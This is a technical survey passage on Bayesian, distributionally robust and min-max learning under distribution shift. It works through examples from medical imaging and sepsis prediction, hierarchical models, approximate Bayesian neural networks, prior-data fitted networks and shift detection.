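# Bayesian, Distributionally Robust and Min-Max Learning Under Distribution Shift

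## The gap between training data and the population in use

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced a model's training data and the distribution of the cases on which people later use the model. Ordinary training assumes that the two are the same. Three families of methods weaken that assumption. Bayesian methods put probabilities on the distributions that remain plausible once the data are in, and average over them. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for the model whose worst result is best over every distribution close to the training data. Other min-max methods look for the best worst result over a list that somebody has written down: patient groups, say, or kinds of image corruption. (The names overlap. DRO is a min-max method too, and "group DRO", in spite of its name, belongs with the lists.)

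### Loss, risk and a change of hospital

A loss is a number that scores one prediction against the truth, for instance 0 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a wrong one. Write $z=(x,y)$ for a case, with an input $x$ (a chest X-ray) and an output $y$ (pneumonia or not), $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $\ell(\theta,z)$ for the loss. The risk of the model under a distribution $P$ is its expected loss there:

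$$R_P(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,\ell(\theta,z).$$

A risk always belongs to some distribution, so "the model's error rate" is an incomplete phrase until one adds "among whom". Since nobody knows $P$ exactly, a developer takes a sample $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and minimizes the average loss on that:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_\theta \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,z_i).$$

This is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It minimizes $R_{\hat P_n}$, where $\hat P_n$ is the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each of the $n$ cases in the sample.

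A model can perform worse at a hospital it wasn't trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained an image-recognition network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They tested it on held-out patients from those two sites and on patients from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 at the two training sites and 0.815 in Indiana. AUC is calculated over pairs of patients, so it is not quite a risk in the sense above, but the problem is the same.

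Part of the explanation is that the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so a rule that ranked patients purely by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether this affected performance, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When they differed roughly tenfold, the model scored higher at the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

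The gap also affects newer systems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool in use at hundreds of US hospitals, on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Across sites, AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the incidence of sepsis from 2.2% to 7.1%. Catching 60% of cases would have required a score threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia.

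The loss in performance varies considerably. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review of six studies, found lower performance on outside data in all six, but the AUC of one prostate-scan classifier fell only from 0.95 to 0.91. Another network's specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, fell from 94% to 70% on a group of older trauma patients.

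### Sampling error and distribution shift

Let $P$ be the distribution behind the training data and $Q$ the one in use. The difference between a model's risk in use and its average loss in training splits exactly in two:

$$R_Q(\hat\theta)-R_{\hat P_n}(\hat\theta)=\underbrace{\big[R_Q(\hat\theta)-R_P(\hat\theta)\big]}_{\text{distribution shift}}+\underbrace{\big[R_P(\hat\theta)-R_{\hat P_n}(\hat\theta)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

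Sampling error exists because a finite sample never matches its source perfectly, and training fits the sample's random quirks along with its real patterns. It shrinks as $n$ grows, at least if the class of models is not too rich. Distribution shift does not shrink with more data from the same source. For example, adding another hundred thousand X-rays from New York to a training set of New York X-rays would not make it representative of Indiana.

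The pneumonia study separates distribution shift from sampling error fairly well. Patients held out from the training hospitals provide an unbiased estimate of performance under $P$, so most of the drop from that estimate to the Indiana result is due to shift. Some of the drop may be sampling error in the test set, because the Indiana set contained only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

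Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, prove a bound with the same structure. For ERM, the risk under $Q$ exceeds the lowest risk attainable there by at most

$$L\cdot d_W(P,Q)+C_n.$$

Here $d_W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn $P$ into $Q$. $L$ bounds how fast the loss can change as a case changes, and $C_n$ contains the remaining terms, including statistical error. They also construct an example in which the harm grows in proportion to the distance, so a better proof for ERM could not improve on that dependence in general.

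Much of the literature uses one phrase for both gaps, sampling error and shift. Wang, Wang and Honorio (2023), in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty*, use "distributional uncertainty" to mean the mismatch that comes from scarce data and disappears as $n$ goes to infinity. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Processing and Learning*, a tutorial on robust methods for wireless systems, speak of a "distributional shift" even when an engineer only substitutes a sample for the true distribution, although they later split an estimation error into a term that vanishes with more data and a term that may not. This makes it easy to mistake a guarantee against sampling error for one against shift. Li and colleagues point out that most existing guarantees for DRO require the radius of the ball to shrink to zero as data accumulate, which makes DRO a treatment for overfitting. One remedy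 is to use a different measure for each gap. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes a method that uses total variation distance (the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any event) for corruption of the source, and Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure built on likelihood ratios, for the statistical error on top of it.

### Kinds of shift

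A distribution over inputs and outputs factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

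In label shift, the frequencies of the outputs change while $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. This suits problems where the output causes the input, as an illness causes its symptoms. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) gives the example of preventive measures that make an infection rarer but don't change the symptoms of those who catch it.

Concept shift is a change in the input-output relation, $P(y\mid x)$, and is usually defined with the inputs unchanged. Michel's thesis, *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), gives the example of two professional translators who follow different conventions, so the same sentence has a different "correct" translation for each.

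Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of a mixture whose groups stay the same. Training data come from $P=\sum_k\alpha_kP_k$, and the model is used on data from $Q=\sum_k\beta_kP_k$. CelebA, a widely used dataset of celebrity photographs, consists of 44% non-blond women, 14% blond women, 41% non-blond men and 1% blond men, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). A hair-colour classifier can fail on most of the blond men with little effect on its average loss. *Change is Hard* (2023) divides subpopulation shift into four basic types (spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance and attribute generalization) and notes that real datasets often contain several at once.

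Data from real hospitals also mix several kinds of shift. In the pneumonia study, the drop in prevalence from Mount Sinai to Indiana looks like label shift, while the image features that revealed which hospital an image came from look like covariate shift. Human curators labelled the Indiana images, whereas software that processed radiologists' reports produced the labels at the other two sites. This difference could alter $P(y\mid x)$ even if the patients themselves did not differ.

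The taxonomy has a deeper problem when some new inputs lie outside the range of the training data. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift then has no definite value, because the training distribution does not determine $P(y\mid x)$ at an $x$ it never produces. If no training image was dark, for example, the training data cannot test the assumption that the relation between image and label is the same at night. Chen and Xia instead define concept shift by pairing each training input with nearby new inputs and comparing their labels.

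### The three objectives

All three families choose $\theta$ by way of risks under distributions other than $\hat P_n$. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Distributional Robustness Bounds Generalization Errors*, write the Bayesian and DRO objectives in a common form, and the group objective in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) fits beside them. With $P$ now standing for any candidate distribution:

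$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{average under a prior:}\quad &\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\pi}\,R_P(\theta)\\
\text{worst case over a ball:}\quad &\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\,d(P,\hat P_n)\le\varepsilon}R_P(\theta)\\
\text{worst case over a list:}\quad &\min_\theta\ \max_{k\in\{1,\dots,K\}}R_{P_k}(\theta)
\end{aligned}
$$

The Bayesian method reduces to ERM when $\pi$ puts all its weight on $\hat P_n$, the distributionally robust method when $\varepsilon=0$, and the min-max method when its list contains only $\hat P_n$. Each can therefore be seen as ERM plus an assumption about how the training sample might differ from the population in use.

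For the Bayesian average, the user supplies a prior, a probability distribution over candidate distributions (or over the parameters that generate them), and the data turn it into the posterior weights $\pi$. Wang and Wang require the true distribution to be among the candidates, and ideally the most probable of them. For a new hospital, the user needs beliefs about how hospitals differ and how often.

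The ball is attractive because the user supplies only a distance measure, $d$, and a radius, $\varepsilon$, with no need for a list of hospitals. Wang and Wang explain why the radius must be neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, the true distribution may fall outside the ball, and the worst-case risk then gives no upper bound on the true risk. If it is very large, the bound is too high to be useful. Michel objects in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* that the ball tends to include distributions that are extremely hard to learn or that don't resemble any shift likely to occur in practice.

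A list requires the user to supply the groups and enough data from each to estimate its risk, which takes knowledge of the domain. The protection also extends to mixtures of the listed groups. A mixture's risk is a weighted average of the groups' risks, so it cannot exceed the risk of the worst group, as *Worst-case low-rank approximations* (2026) notes for group DRO. The protection therefore covers a hospital whose patients are a new blend of the listed groups, but not one with a scanner that appears nowhere in the list.

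### What "reliable" can mean

A model with low average risk does well over the distributions it is likely to meet, with the likelihoods taken from somewhere. A bound on the worst risk promises that no distribution in some set will push the expected loss above a given level. Calibration concerns the model's stated confidence: of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% chance of pneumonia, about 20% should have it. And regret compares the model with the best that anyone could have done in the same place:

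$$\text{Regret}_P(\theta)=R_P(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}R_P(\theta').$$

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a small example in which low worst-case risk and low worst-case regret are conflicting goals. The task is to guess the mean of a number under squared loss, where the number follows one of two distributions. Under $P_1$ it is always 0.1. Under $P_2$ it is 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.5 and no guess can bring the risk below 0.25. The only guesses available are 0.3 and 0.6.

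| Guess | Risk under $P_1$ | Risk under $P_2$ | Worst risk | Worst regret | Average risk, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.255 |

The worst-risk rule selects 0.6, while the regret rule and the equal-weights average both select 0.3. Compared with 0.3, choosing 0.6 lowers the loss by 0.03 under the noisy distribution $P_2$, where most of the loss is unavoidable, but raises it by 0.21 under the quiet one. An average that put more than 7/8 of its weight on $P_2$ would also select 0.6.

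The example doesn't settle which rule is better, because Agarwal and Zhang also give one that points the other way. One model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 under two distributions. A second has a risk of slightly more than 0.5 under the first distribution and 0.4 under the other. A third has risks of 0 and 1, so regret under the first distribution is measured against its risk of 0. The regret rule picks the first model because its largest regret is slightly smaller than the second's. The worst-risk rule picks the second model, which they concede is arguably the right choice.

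AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model with a high AUC can still be poorly calibrated, assigning patients the wrong probabilities. In the pneumonia study, the calibration slope, which would be 1 for a well-calibrated model, ranged from 0.047 to 10.4 depending on where Zech and colleagues trained and tested the model. A review of Alzheimer's detection, *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), also warns that calibration often degrades under shift even when accuracy holds up, and notes that the studies it covers report accuracy far more often than calibration.

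(For AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, the lists of requirements are longer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) has consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on their surroundings or keep a memory.)

These methods have different goals. Bayesian averaging is meant to achieve low average risk under $\pi$, and its probabilities are calibrated on average over $\pi$ if the prior and the model are correct. DRO and group DRO are meant to bound the worst-case risk. Agarwal and Zhang keep the min-max form but replace risk with regret. When an experiment ranks all of these methods by a single score, the choice of score therefore partly determines the result.

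### Robustness and adaptation

All three objectives produce a fixed model. The alternative is to change the model when conditions change. The February 2026 wireless tutorial by Wang and colleagues illustrates the difference with a driver in fog. An adaptive driver gauges how thick the fog is and adjusts the lamps to suit, while a robust driver goes slowly however thick it is.

An adaptive designer keeps updating an estimate of the true conditions and re-solves the problem each time, which works if the estimate is accurate. A robust designer expects the estimate to be inaccurate and picks one decision that stays satisfactory for all conditions in a neighbourhood of it. Adaptation needs up-to-date information and the resources to act on it. Without new observations, robustness is the only option left, and Wang and colleagues call it indispensable in that case.

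The two can be combined. For example, a hospital can solve a robust objective again next year with data from that year's patients. Bayesian methods have a built-in rule for updating on new data, which is to use the posterior from the old data as the prior for the new.

Each of the four health systems adapted the sepsis model before switching it on, by having the parameters tuned on its own past patients. The alarm score needed for equal sensitivity still ranged from 14 to 37 across the four. The new version beat the old one at every site, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because Epic had also replaced the old logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees.

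## Bayesian learning averages over plausible distributions

Bayesian statistics assigns probabilities to anything unknown, including the distribution that future cases will come from. The argument for this is that anyone who must act without knowing the distribution will in effect weight some possibilities more than others, so it is better to state those weights openly as probabilities. Bayes' rule then updates the probabilities as data arrive, and the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss. An implausible distribution gets little weight in this calculation, whereas a worst-case rule ignores how plausible each distribution in its set is.

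A theorem also supports the argument. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, consider a predictor scored on a random stream of tasks by the log loss, $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. The Bayesian predictor whose prior matches the distribution of the tasks has the lowest possible expected loss. Any other predictor's expected loss is higher by exactly the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the Bayesian predictions to its own. The result holds for samples of any size, but the condition that the prior match the tasks is demanding, and much of the dispute about Bayesian methods under shift concerns that condition.

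### From prior to prediction

Let $w$ stand for the unknown numbers that describe how outcomes arise from inputs, so that each value of $w$ gives a conditional distribution $p(y\mid x,w)$. The prior $p(w)$ holds the probabilities of the different values before any data arrive. Given training data $D=\{(x_i,y_i)\}_{i=1}^n$ with outcomes that are independent once $w$ and the inputs are known, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of what happened:

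$$p(w\mid D)\ \propto\ p(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i\mid x_i,w).$$

This is the posterior. To predict the outcome $y^*$ for a new input $x^*$, one averages the predictions of all the values of $w$, weighted by the posterior:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,D)=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

Bayesian learning averages the predictions of the plausible distributions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, to get the posterior predictive distribution. Suppose a clinic's pneumonia rate is either 10% or 30%, with equal prior probabilities, and two of the first ten patients have pneumonia. The likelihoods are $0.1^2\times0.9^8\approx0.0043$ and $0.3^2\times0.7^8\approx0.0052$, so the posterior probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55. The chance that the next patient has pneumonia is $0.45\times10\%+0.55\times30\%\approx21\%$.

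If an unnecessary course of antibiotics has a loss of 1 and an untreated pneumonia has a loss of 9, the expected loss for the next patient is 0.79 with treatment and 1.89 without it, so the clinic should treat the patient.

### Averaging risks is the same as averaging distributions

The Bayesian objective averages the risk $R_P(\theta)$ over candidate distributions $P$ with weights $\pi$. Wang and Wang prove that this average equals the risk under one particular distribution, the mean $\bar P$, which gives each event the average of its probabilities: $\bar P(A)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\pi}P(A)$. The proof is a single line:

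$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\pi}R_P(\theta)=\int\!\!\int \ell(\theta,z)\,dP(z)\,d\pi(P)=\int \ell(\theta,z)\,d\bar P(z)=R_{\bar P}(\theta).$$

The middle step swaps the order of two averages, which Fubini's theorem permits if the expected absolute loss is finite. The weights also must not depend on $\theta$, which they would if patients or doctors changed their behaviour in response to the model.

So a Bayesian who minimizes expected loss is doing ordinary risk minimization on a different distribution. The spread of $\pi$ has no effect of its own. In the clinic, certainty that the rate is 21% leads to the same treatment as being torn between 10% and 30%. Minimizing average regret also gives the same $\theta$ as minimizing average risk, because the lowest attainable risk under each $P$ doesn't depend on the $\theta$ one chooses. (The lemma doesn't cover AUC, which is not linear in $P$.)

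The form of $\bar P$ depends on the prior. The most popular prior over whole distributions is the Dirichlet process, for which the user supplies a guess $G$ at the distribution and a number $a>0$ for how much they trust it. For any division of the possible cases into cells $A_1,\dots,A_k$, the prior gives the cell probabilities a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of numbers that sum to 1, with parameters $aG(A_1),\dots,aG(A_k)$. A cell's mean probability is its parameter divided by the sum of the parameters, which equals $G(A_j)$ before any data arrive.

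Now assume that the $n$ training cases are independent draws from one distribution. Observing $n_j$ cases in cell $j$ adds $n_j$ to its parameter, and $n_j=n\hat P_n(A_j)$, so the posterior mean is

$$\bar P(A_j)=\frac{aG(A_j)+n_j}{a+n}=\frac{a}{a+n}\,G(A_j)+\frac{n}{a+n}\,\hat P_n(A_j).$$

This holds for every way of dividing up the cases, so it holds for the distributions themselves. By the lemma, the Bayesian objective becomes

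$$\min_\theta\ \frac{a}{a+n}R_G(\theta)+\frac{n}{a+n}R_{\hat P_n}(\theta).$$

With $a=5$ and $n=20$, the guess gets weight 0.2 and the data 0.8, so the guess counts for as much as five imaginary patients. If the guess has a pneumonia rate of 10% and 6 of the 20 patients have pneumonia, the posterior mean is $0.2\times10\%+0.8\times30\%=26\%$. Dividing the objective by its second weight gives $R_{\hat P_n}(\theta)+\frac an R_G(\theta)$, which is ERM plus a penalty. Wang and Wang use this form to connect regularization with Bayesian methods.

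Choosing $G$ is the hard part. Wang and colleagues remark in *Learning Against Distributional Uncertainty* that users usually have no knowledge to base the choice on, and that defaulting to a uniform distribution may not be convincing.

With 2,000 patients, the weight on $G$ falls to 0.25%, so $\bar P$ is almost exactly the empirical distribution of the training data. Because all cases are assumed to come from one distribution, the prior helps only with sampling error, not with distribution shift. To handle shift, a Bayesian has to model the deployment population separately from the population that produced the training data.

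### When covariate shift needs no correction

When only the inputs change, a Bayesian can sometimes ignore the shift altogether. Let $\eta$ describe the distribution of the inputs in training and $\eta^*$ their distribution in use. The argument needs four assumptions:

1. The true conditional distribution is $p(y\mid x,w)$ for some value of $w$ that the prior does not rule out.
2. That value is the same in training and in use.
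3. Once $w$ and the inputs are known, the outcomes are independent of each other and of $\eta$ and $\eta^*$.
4. The prior treats the inputs and the conditional as unrelated: $p(w,\eta,\eta^*)=p(w)\,p(\eta,\eta^*)$.

If the inputs are independent draws given $\eta$ and $\eta^*$, the posterior after the training data and one new input is then

$$p(w,\eta,\eta^*\mid D,x^*)\ \propto\ \Big[p(w)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,w)\Big]\Big[p(\eta,\eta^*)\,p(x^*\mid\eta^*)\prod_i p(x_i\mid\eta)\Big].$$

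The second bracket does not contain $w$, so integrating it over $\eta$ and $\eta^*$ gives a constant, which leaves $p(w\mid D,x^*)=p(w\mid D)$. The new input does not change the posterior, so the posterior predictive formula applies unchanged. Hülskamp and colleagues use the same factorization to simplify the predictions in one of their experiments.

This seems to clash with a common correction for covariate shift, which gives more weight to the training cases that most resemble the new ones. That correction can help when the class of models is too simple. The best straight line through a curve depends on where the points are, so it makes sense to fit the line where the new inputs will be. If the class contains the curve, the correction is unnecessary.

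Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, regard the same property of the classical posterior as a defect. They argue that a new input $x^*$ far from the training data should make predictions less certain, but in the classical model it does not affect the predictive uncertainty, i.e., the posterior stays the same whatever $x^*$ is.

This overstates the problem, because predictions can become less certain even when the posterior does not change. Suppose $y=wx$ plus noise, and the posterior standard deviation of the slope $w$ is 0.5. Uncertainty about the slope contributes a standard deviation of 0.05 to the prediction at $x=0.1$, and of 2 at $x=4$. The classical model's uncertainty does grow with distance here, although it might grow too little in a model with a different form.

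The objection is stronger against assumptions 2 and 4. A hospital with unusually old patients may also diagnose differently, in which case unusual inputs are evidence that the conditional has changed. Slavutsky and Blei drop the independence and let the prior on $w$ depend on both the training inputs and the new input. They train a network to map each new input to an approximate posterior over the weights of the prediction layer. Since shifted data are usually unavailable during training, they use small random resamples of the training set, some of which have unusual inputs by chance. They report better accuracy and calibration than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

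Assumption 1 also gives less protection than it seems to, because a prior can leave the truth possible and still put most of its weight on functions that behave badly away from the data.

### A probability model for the shift itself

If the conditional does change from place to place, a Bayesian can put probabilities on the changes. The standard tool is a hierarchical model, in which each site has its own parameters and the parameters of all sites come from a common distribution. Let $\mu_j$ be the average of some measurement at hospital $j$, and $y_{ij}$ its value for patient $i$ there:

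$$\mu_j\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\tau^2),\qquad y_{ij}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_j,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation between hospitals and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between patients in the same hospital. In this example, $\tau=3$ and $\sigma=10$ are known, $\mu$ has a flat prior, and there are four hospitals with 100 patients each. Each hospital's sample mean has variance $9+100/100=10$ around $\mu$, so the average over the four hospitals estimates $\mu$ with variance $10/4=2.5$. A fifth hospital's true mean has variance 9 around $\mu$, so its predictive variance is $9+2.5=11.5$, a standard deviation of about 3.4.

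A model that pooled the 400 patients as if they came from a single hospital would give a variance of $100/400=0.25$, a standard deviation of 0.5. Larger samples make the discrepancy worse:

| Training data | Variance for the new hospital's mean, pooled model | Same, hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hospitals, 100 patients each | 0.25 | 11.5 |
| 4 hospitals, 10,000 patients each | 0.0025 | 11.25 |
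| 40 hospitals, 100 patients each | 0.025 | 9.25 |

Increasing the number of hospitals tenfold reduces the variance more than increasing the number of patients a hundredfold, but the variance cannot fall below 9 without data from the new hospital. The average of 25 patients from that hospital has variance $100/25=4$ around the hospital's mean, so observing them reduces the posterior variance to $1/(1/11.5+1/4)\approx3.0$. In the updated estimate, the new patients have 74% of the weight and the other hospitals have 26%. The same model thus makes cautious predictions at first and adapts as data arrive.

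This approach assumes that the new hospital comes from the same population of hospitals as the old ones, which is doubtful if, say, all the old ones are large teaching hospitals. It also depends on $\tau$, which is rarely known. Four sites, as in the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, allow only a rough estimate of $\tau$, so its prior matters a good deal.

### Computing the average for a neural network

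The hospital example has an exact solution. In a Bayesian neural network, however, $w$ holds all the weights, often millions of them, and nobody can calculate the integral over them exactly, so researchers use several approximations.

The Laplace approximation works on a network that somebody has already trained. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, explain why ordinary training does half the work. If the loss is the log loss, summed over the cases, and training includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights, then the total training loss $\mathcal L(w)$ equals minus the log of the posterior under a Gaussian prior, up to a constant. Training therefore looks for a peak of the posterior, $\hat w$. The remaining step is to measure how sharply the loss curves there and to fit a Gaussian with the matching width:

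$$p(w\mid D)\approx\mathcal N(\hat w,H^{-1}),\qquad H=\nabla^2\mathcal L(\hat w).$$

For a single weight with a curvature of 4, the variance is 1/4 and the standard deviation is 0.5. One way to predict is to draw weights from this Gaussian and average the network's outputs. Daxberger and colleagues warn that this can work poorly with the usual approximations to $H$, and recommend replacing the network with a linear approximation around $\hat w$. $H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so a million weights give it a trillion entries. Users therefore keep only part of the matrix or treat only the last layer as uncertain.

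Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions $q(w)$, such as an independent Gaussian for every weight, and searches it for the member closest to the posterior. It does so by maximizing

$$\mathbb E_{w\sim q}\log p(D\mid w)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big),$$

where the first term favours weights that fit the data and the second keeps $q$ near the prior. According to Daxberger and colleagues, the popular versions need considerable changes to the training procedure, and are slower and usually less stable than ordinary training unless carefully tuned.

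Monte Carlo dropout is a related method that takes less compute. Many networks randomly switch off some of their units during training. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages the predictions from several runs.

Sampling methods, chiefly Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), move through the space of weights so that, in the long run, the time they spend in each region is proportional to its posterior probability. They can approximate the posterior as closely as desired, but for large networks this often takes too much computing time to be practical.

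A deep ensemble is a simpler method that trains several networks from different random starting points and averages their predicted probabilities. The networks aren't guaranteed to appear in proportion to the posterior, but they can reach several of its peaks, whereas a Laplace approximation describes the neighbourhood of one. The log loss of the averaged prediction also never exceeds the average log loss of the networks. For example, if two networks give the right answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their log losses average 0.65, while the averaged probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.51.

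### Networks pretrained on a synthetic prior

All of these methods start over for each new dataset. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) replaces this repeated work with a single round of pretraining, as *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes. Researchers write a program that generates artificial datasets, each from a randomly chosen process. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to read some labelled rows of a dataset and predict the labels of others. The posterior predictive distribution, with the generating program as the prior, achieves the lowest possible log loss on these tasks, so the trained network approximates it. Given a real table, the network makes its predictions in one pass. TabPFN and TabICL are leading examples.

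Prior-data fitted networks (PFNs) can approximate the Bayesian posterior predictive distribution well. Hülskamp and colleagues trained a PFN on a prior simple enough for a long MCMC run to supply a reference, and the PFN's predictions came very close to that reference. The remaining gap was mostly at dataset sizes that were rare in pretraining. PFNs from separate training runs still disagreed somewhat, even on larger datasets. Ensembles of PFNs predicted consistently better than their average member, while variational inference and sampling over a PFN's weights improved predictions little.

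The prior is a bigger worry. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) point out in *When to Trust a PFN* that most generating programs draw the labelled rows and the query rows from the same process, so the network approximates correct inference assuming no shift. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine pretrained tabular models on data with real shifts and report that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the kind of shift. In *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts*, Perciballi, Fall and colleagues (2026) altered only the query rows in six datasets of gut bacteria. Accuracy fell even though they did not directly alter the most informative species, and it fell most when they replaced zeros with plausible non-zero values.

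The natural Bayesian response to distribution shift is to include it in the prior. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) did this in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*. They generated each artificial dataset from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes plus noise. A second causal model takes the date as input and changes the strength of a few links in the first. By pretraining on about 30 million of these drifting datasets, the neural network learns to extrapolate from the dated rows it is given to later ones.

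On ten real datasets with drift over time, accuracy rose from 0.712 for the strongest baseline to 0.736, while AUC rose only from 0.820 to 0.822. Calibration error (the typical gap between stated confidence and accuracy) fell more clearly, from 0.083 to 0.062. On eight synthetic datasets, accuracy rose from 0.665 to 0.754. Helli and colleagues attribute part of the larger synthetic gain to stronger shifts in the synthetic tests and more complicated ones in the real data. On real data without shift, the drift-protected model was slightly less accurate than the best ordinary TabPFN (0.814 against 0.822).

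In 2026 other groups widened the range of shifts. *Shaping the Prior* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) uses a prior that includes shortcuts, which are columns that predict the label well in the labelled rows but weakly, or in the opposite direction, in the query rows. Adding the paper's set of shifts to a basic prior raised AUC from 0.788 to 0.801 on one standard benchmark, but adding it to a richer prior lowered AUC from 0.832 to 0.819. These benchmarks contain no deliberate shift, so they mostly measure how much the protection hurts ordinary performance, not how much it helps under shift.

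In *TAFFY*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) built half of their pretraining tasks by mixing rows from up to four related environments, and they obtained the best average rank on all 11 of their benchmark suites. But the labelled rows and the query rows come from the same environments, so these tasks train the network to learn from mixed data, not to predict in an environment it has no labels from.

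A prior over one kind of shift may not help with others. Nguyen and colleagues tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 14 datasets, only one of which splits its data by date. The others involve shifts such as a different hospital, region or artistic style. The drift prior lowered accuracy on the shifted data by 1.4 percentage points on average, and by 2.2 points on the datasets where the shift was already harmful.

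This fits the analysis by Hülskamp and colleagues, who divide deployment tasks into those the prior could have generated and those it could not. For the second group, there is no posterior predictive to approximate, and pretraining does not control what the network does. It is also hard to tell in advance which group a task belongs to. A doctor can dispute the prior in a hierarchical model, which is a few numbers such as $\tau$. But a PFN's prior is implicit in its weights, and *What Language Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that users cannot inspect it or edit it feature by feature.

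### Deciding when to abstain

A system that can pass a case to a human doesn't need to be right about everything. Suppose that a wrong diagnosis costs 1 and a referral costs $c$. Choosing the most probable diagnosis has an expected cost of $1-\max_y p(y\mid x^*,D)$, so the system should refer the case when

$$1-\max_y p(y\mid x^*,D)>c.$$

With $c=0.1$, the system refers a case to a doctor whenever no diagnosis reaches 90% probability. Averaging over $w$ matters here because a single network may be overconfident. If three networks give pneumonia probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the average is 0.78, so the system refers the case, although the first network alone would have diagnosed pneumonia.

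Three networks that all output 0.78 would lead to the same referral, since by the lemma only the average affects the immediate decision. Disagreement among the networks is informative about whether more data would help. However, Hülskamp and colleagues show that it cannot detect an error that all the networks share.

Nguyen and colleagues tested how well uncertainty works as a warning under shift, for whole batches of cases rather than single ones. One of their baselines raises an alarm when the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, is unusually high. It flagged at least 97% of the batches in six of the seven harmful shifts, and 77% in the seventh, where the model moved from one heart clinic's patients to another's. But it was also prone to false alarms. When they applied a model of men's incomes to women, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet the alarm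 went off every time.

Their own method briefly retrains the last layers of the PFN to contradict its original predictions on the new batch while still labelling a set of known cases correctly. On familiar data these aims conflict, and the error on the known cases stays high. They conflict less on shifted data, so an unusually low error triggers the alarm. The alarm did not go off in the income example, but on data from a Portuguese bank before and after the 2008 crash, it went off at least 98% of the time, although accuracy had fallen by only 4.4 points, just under the threshold for harm.

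If the settings are fixed in advance, the chance of a false alarm on unshifted data is at most $\alpha+1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the nominal rate and $K$ is the number of calibration runs. This is about 7% for $\alpha=0.05$ and $K=50$. The guarantee doesn't cover the main results, because Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate using data they knew to be shifted. The method uses only inputs, and they place pure label shift and concept shift outside its scope.

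## Distributionally robust optimization guards against every distribution near the data

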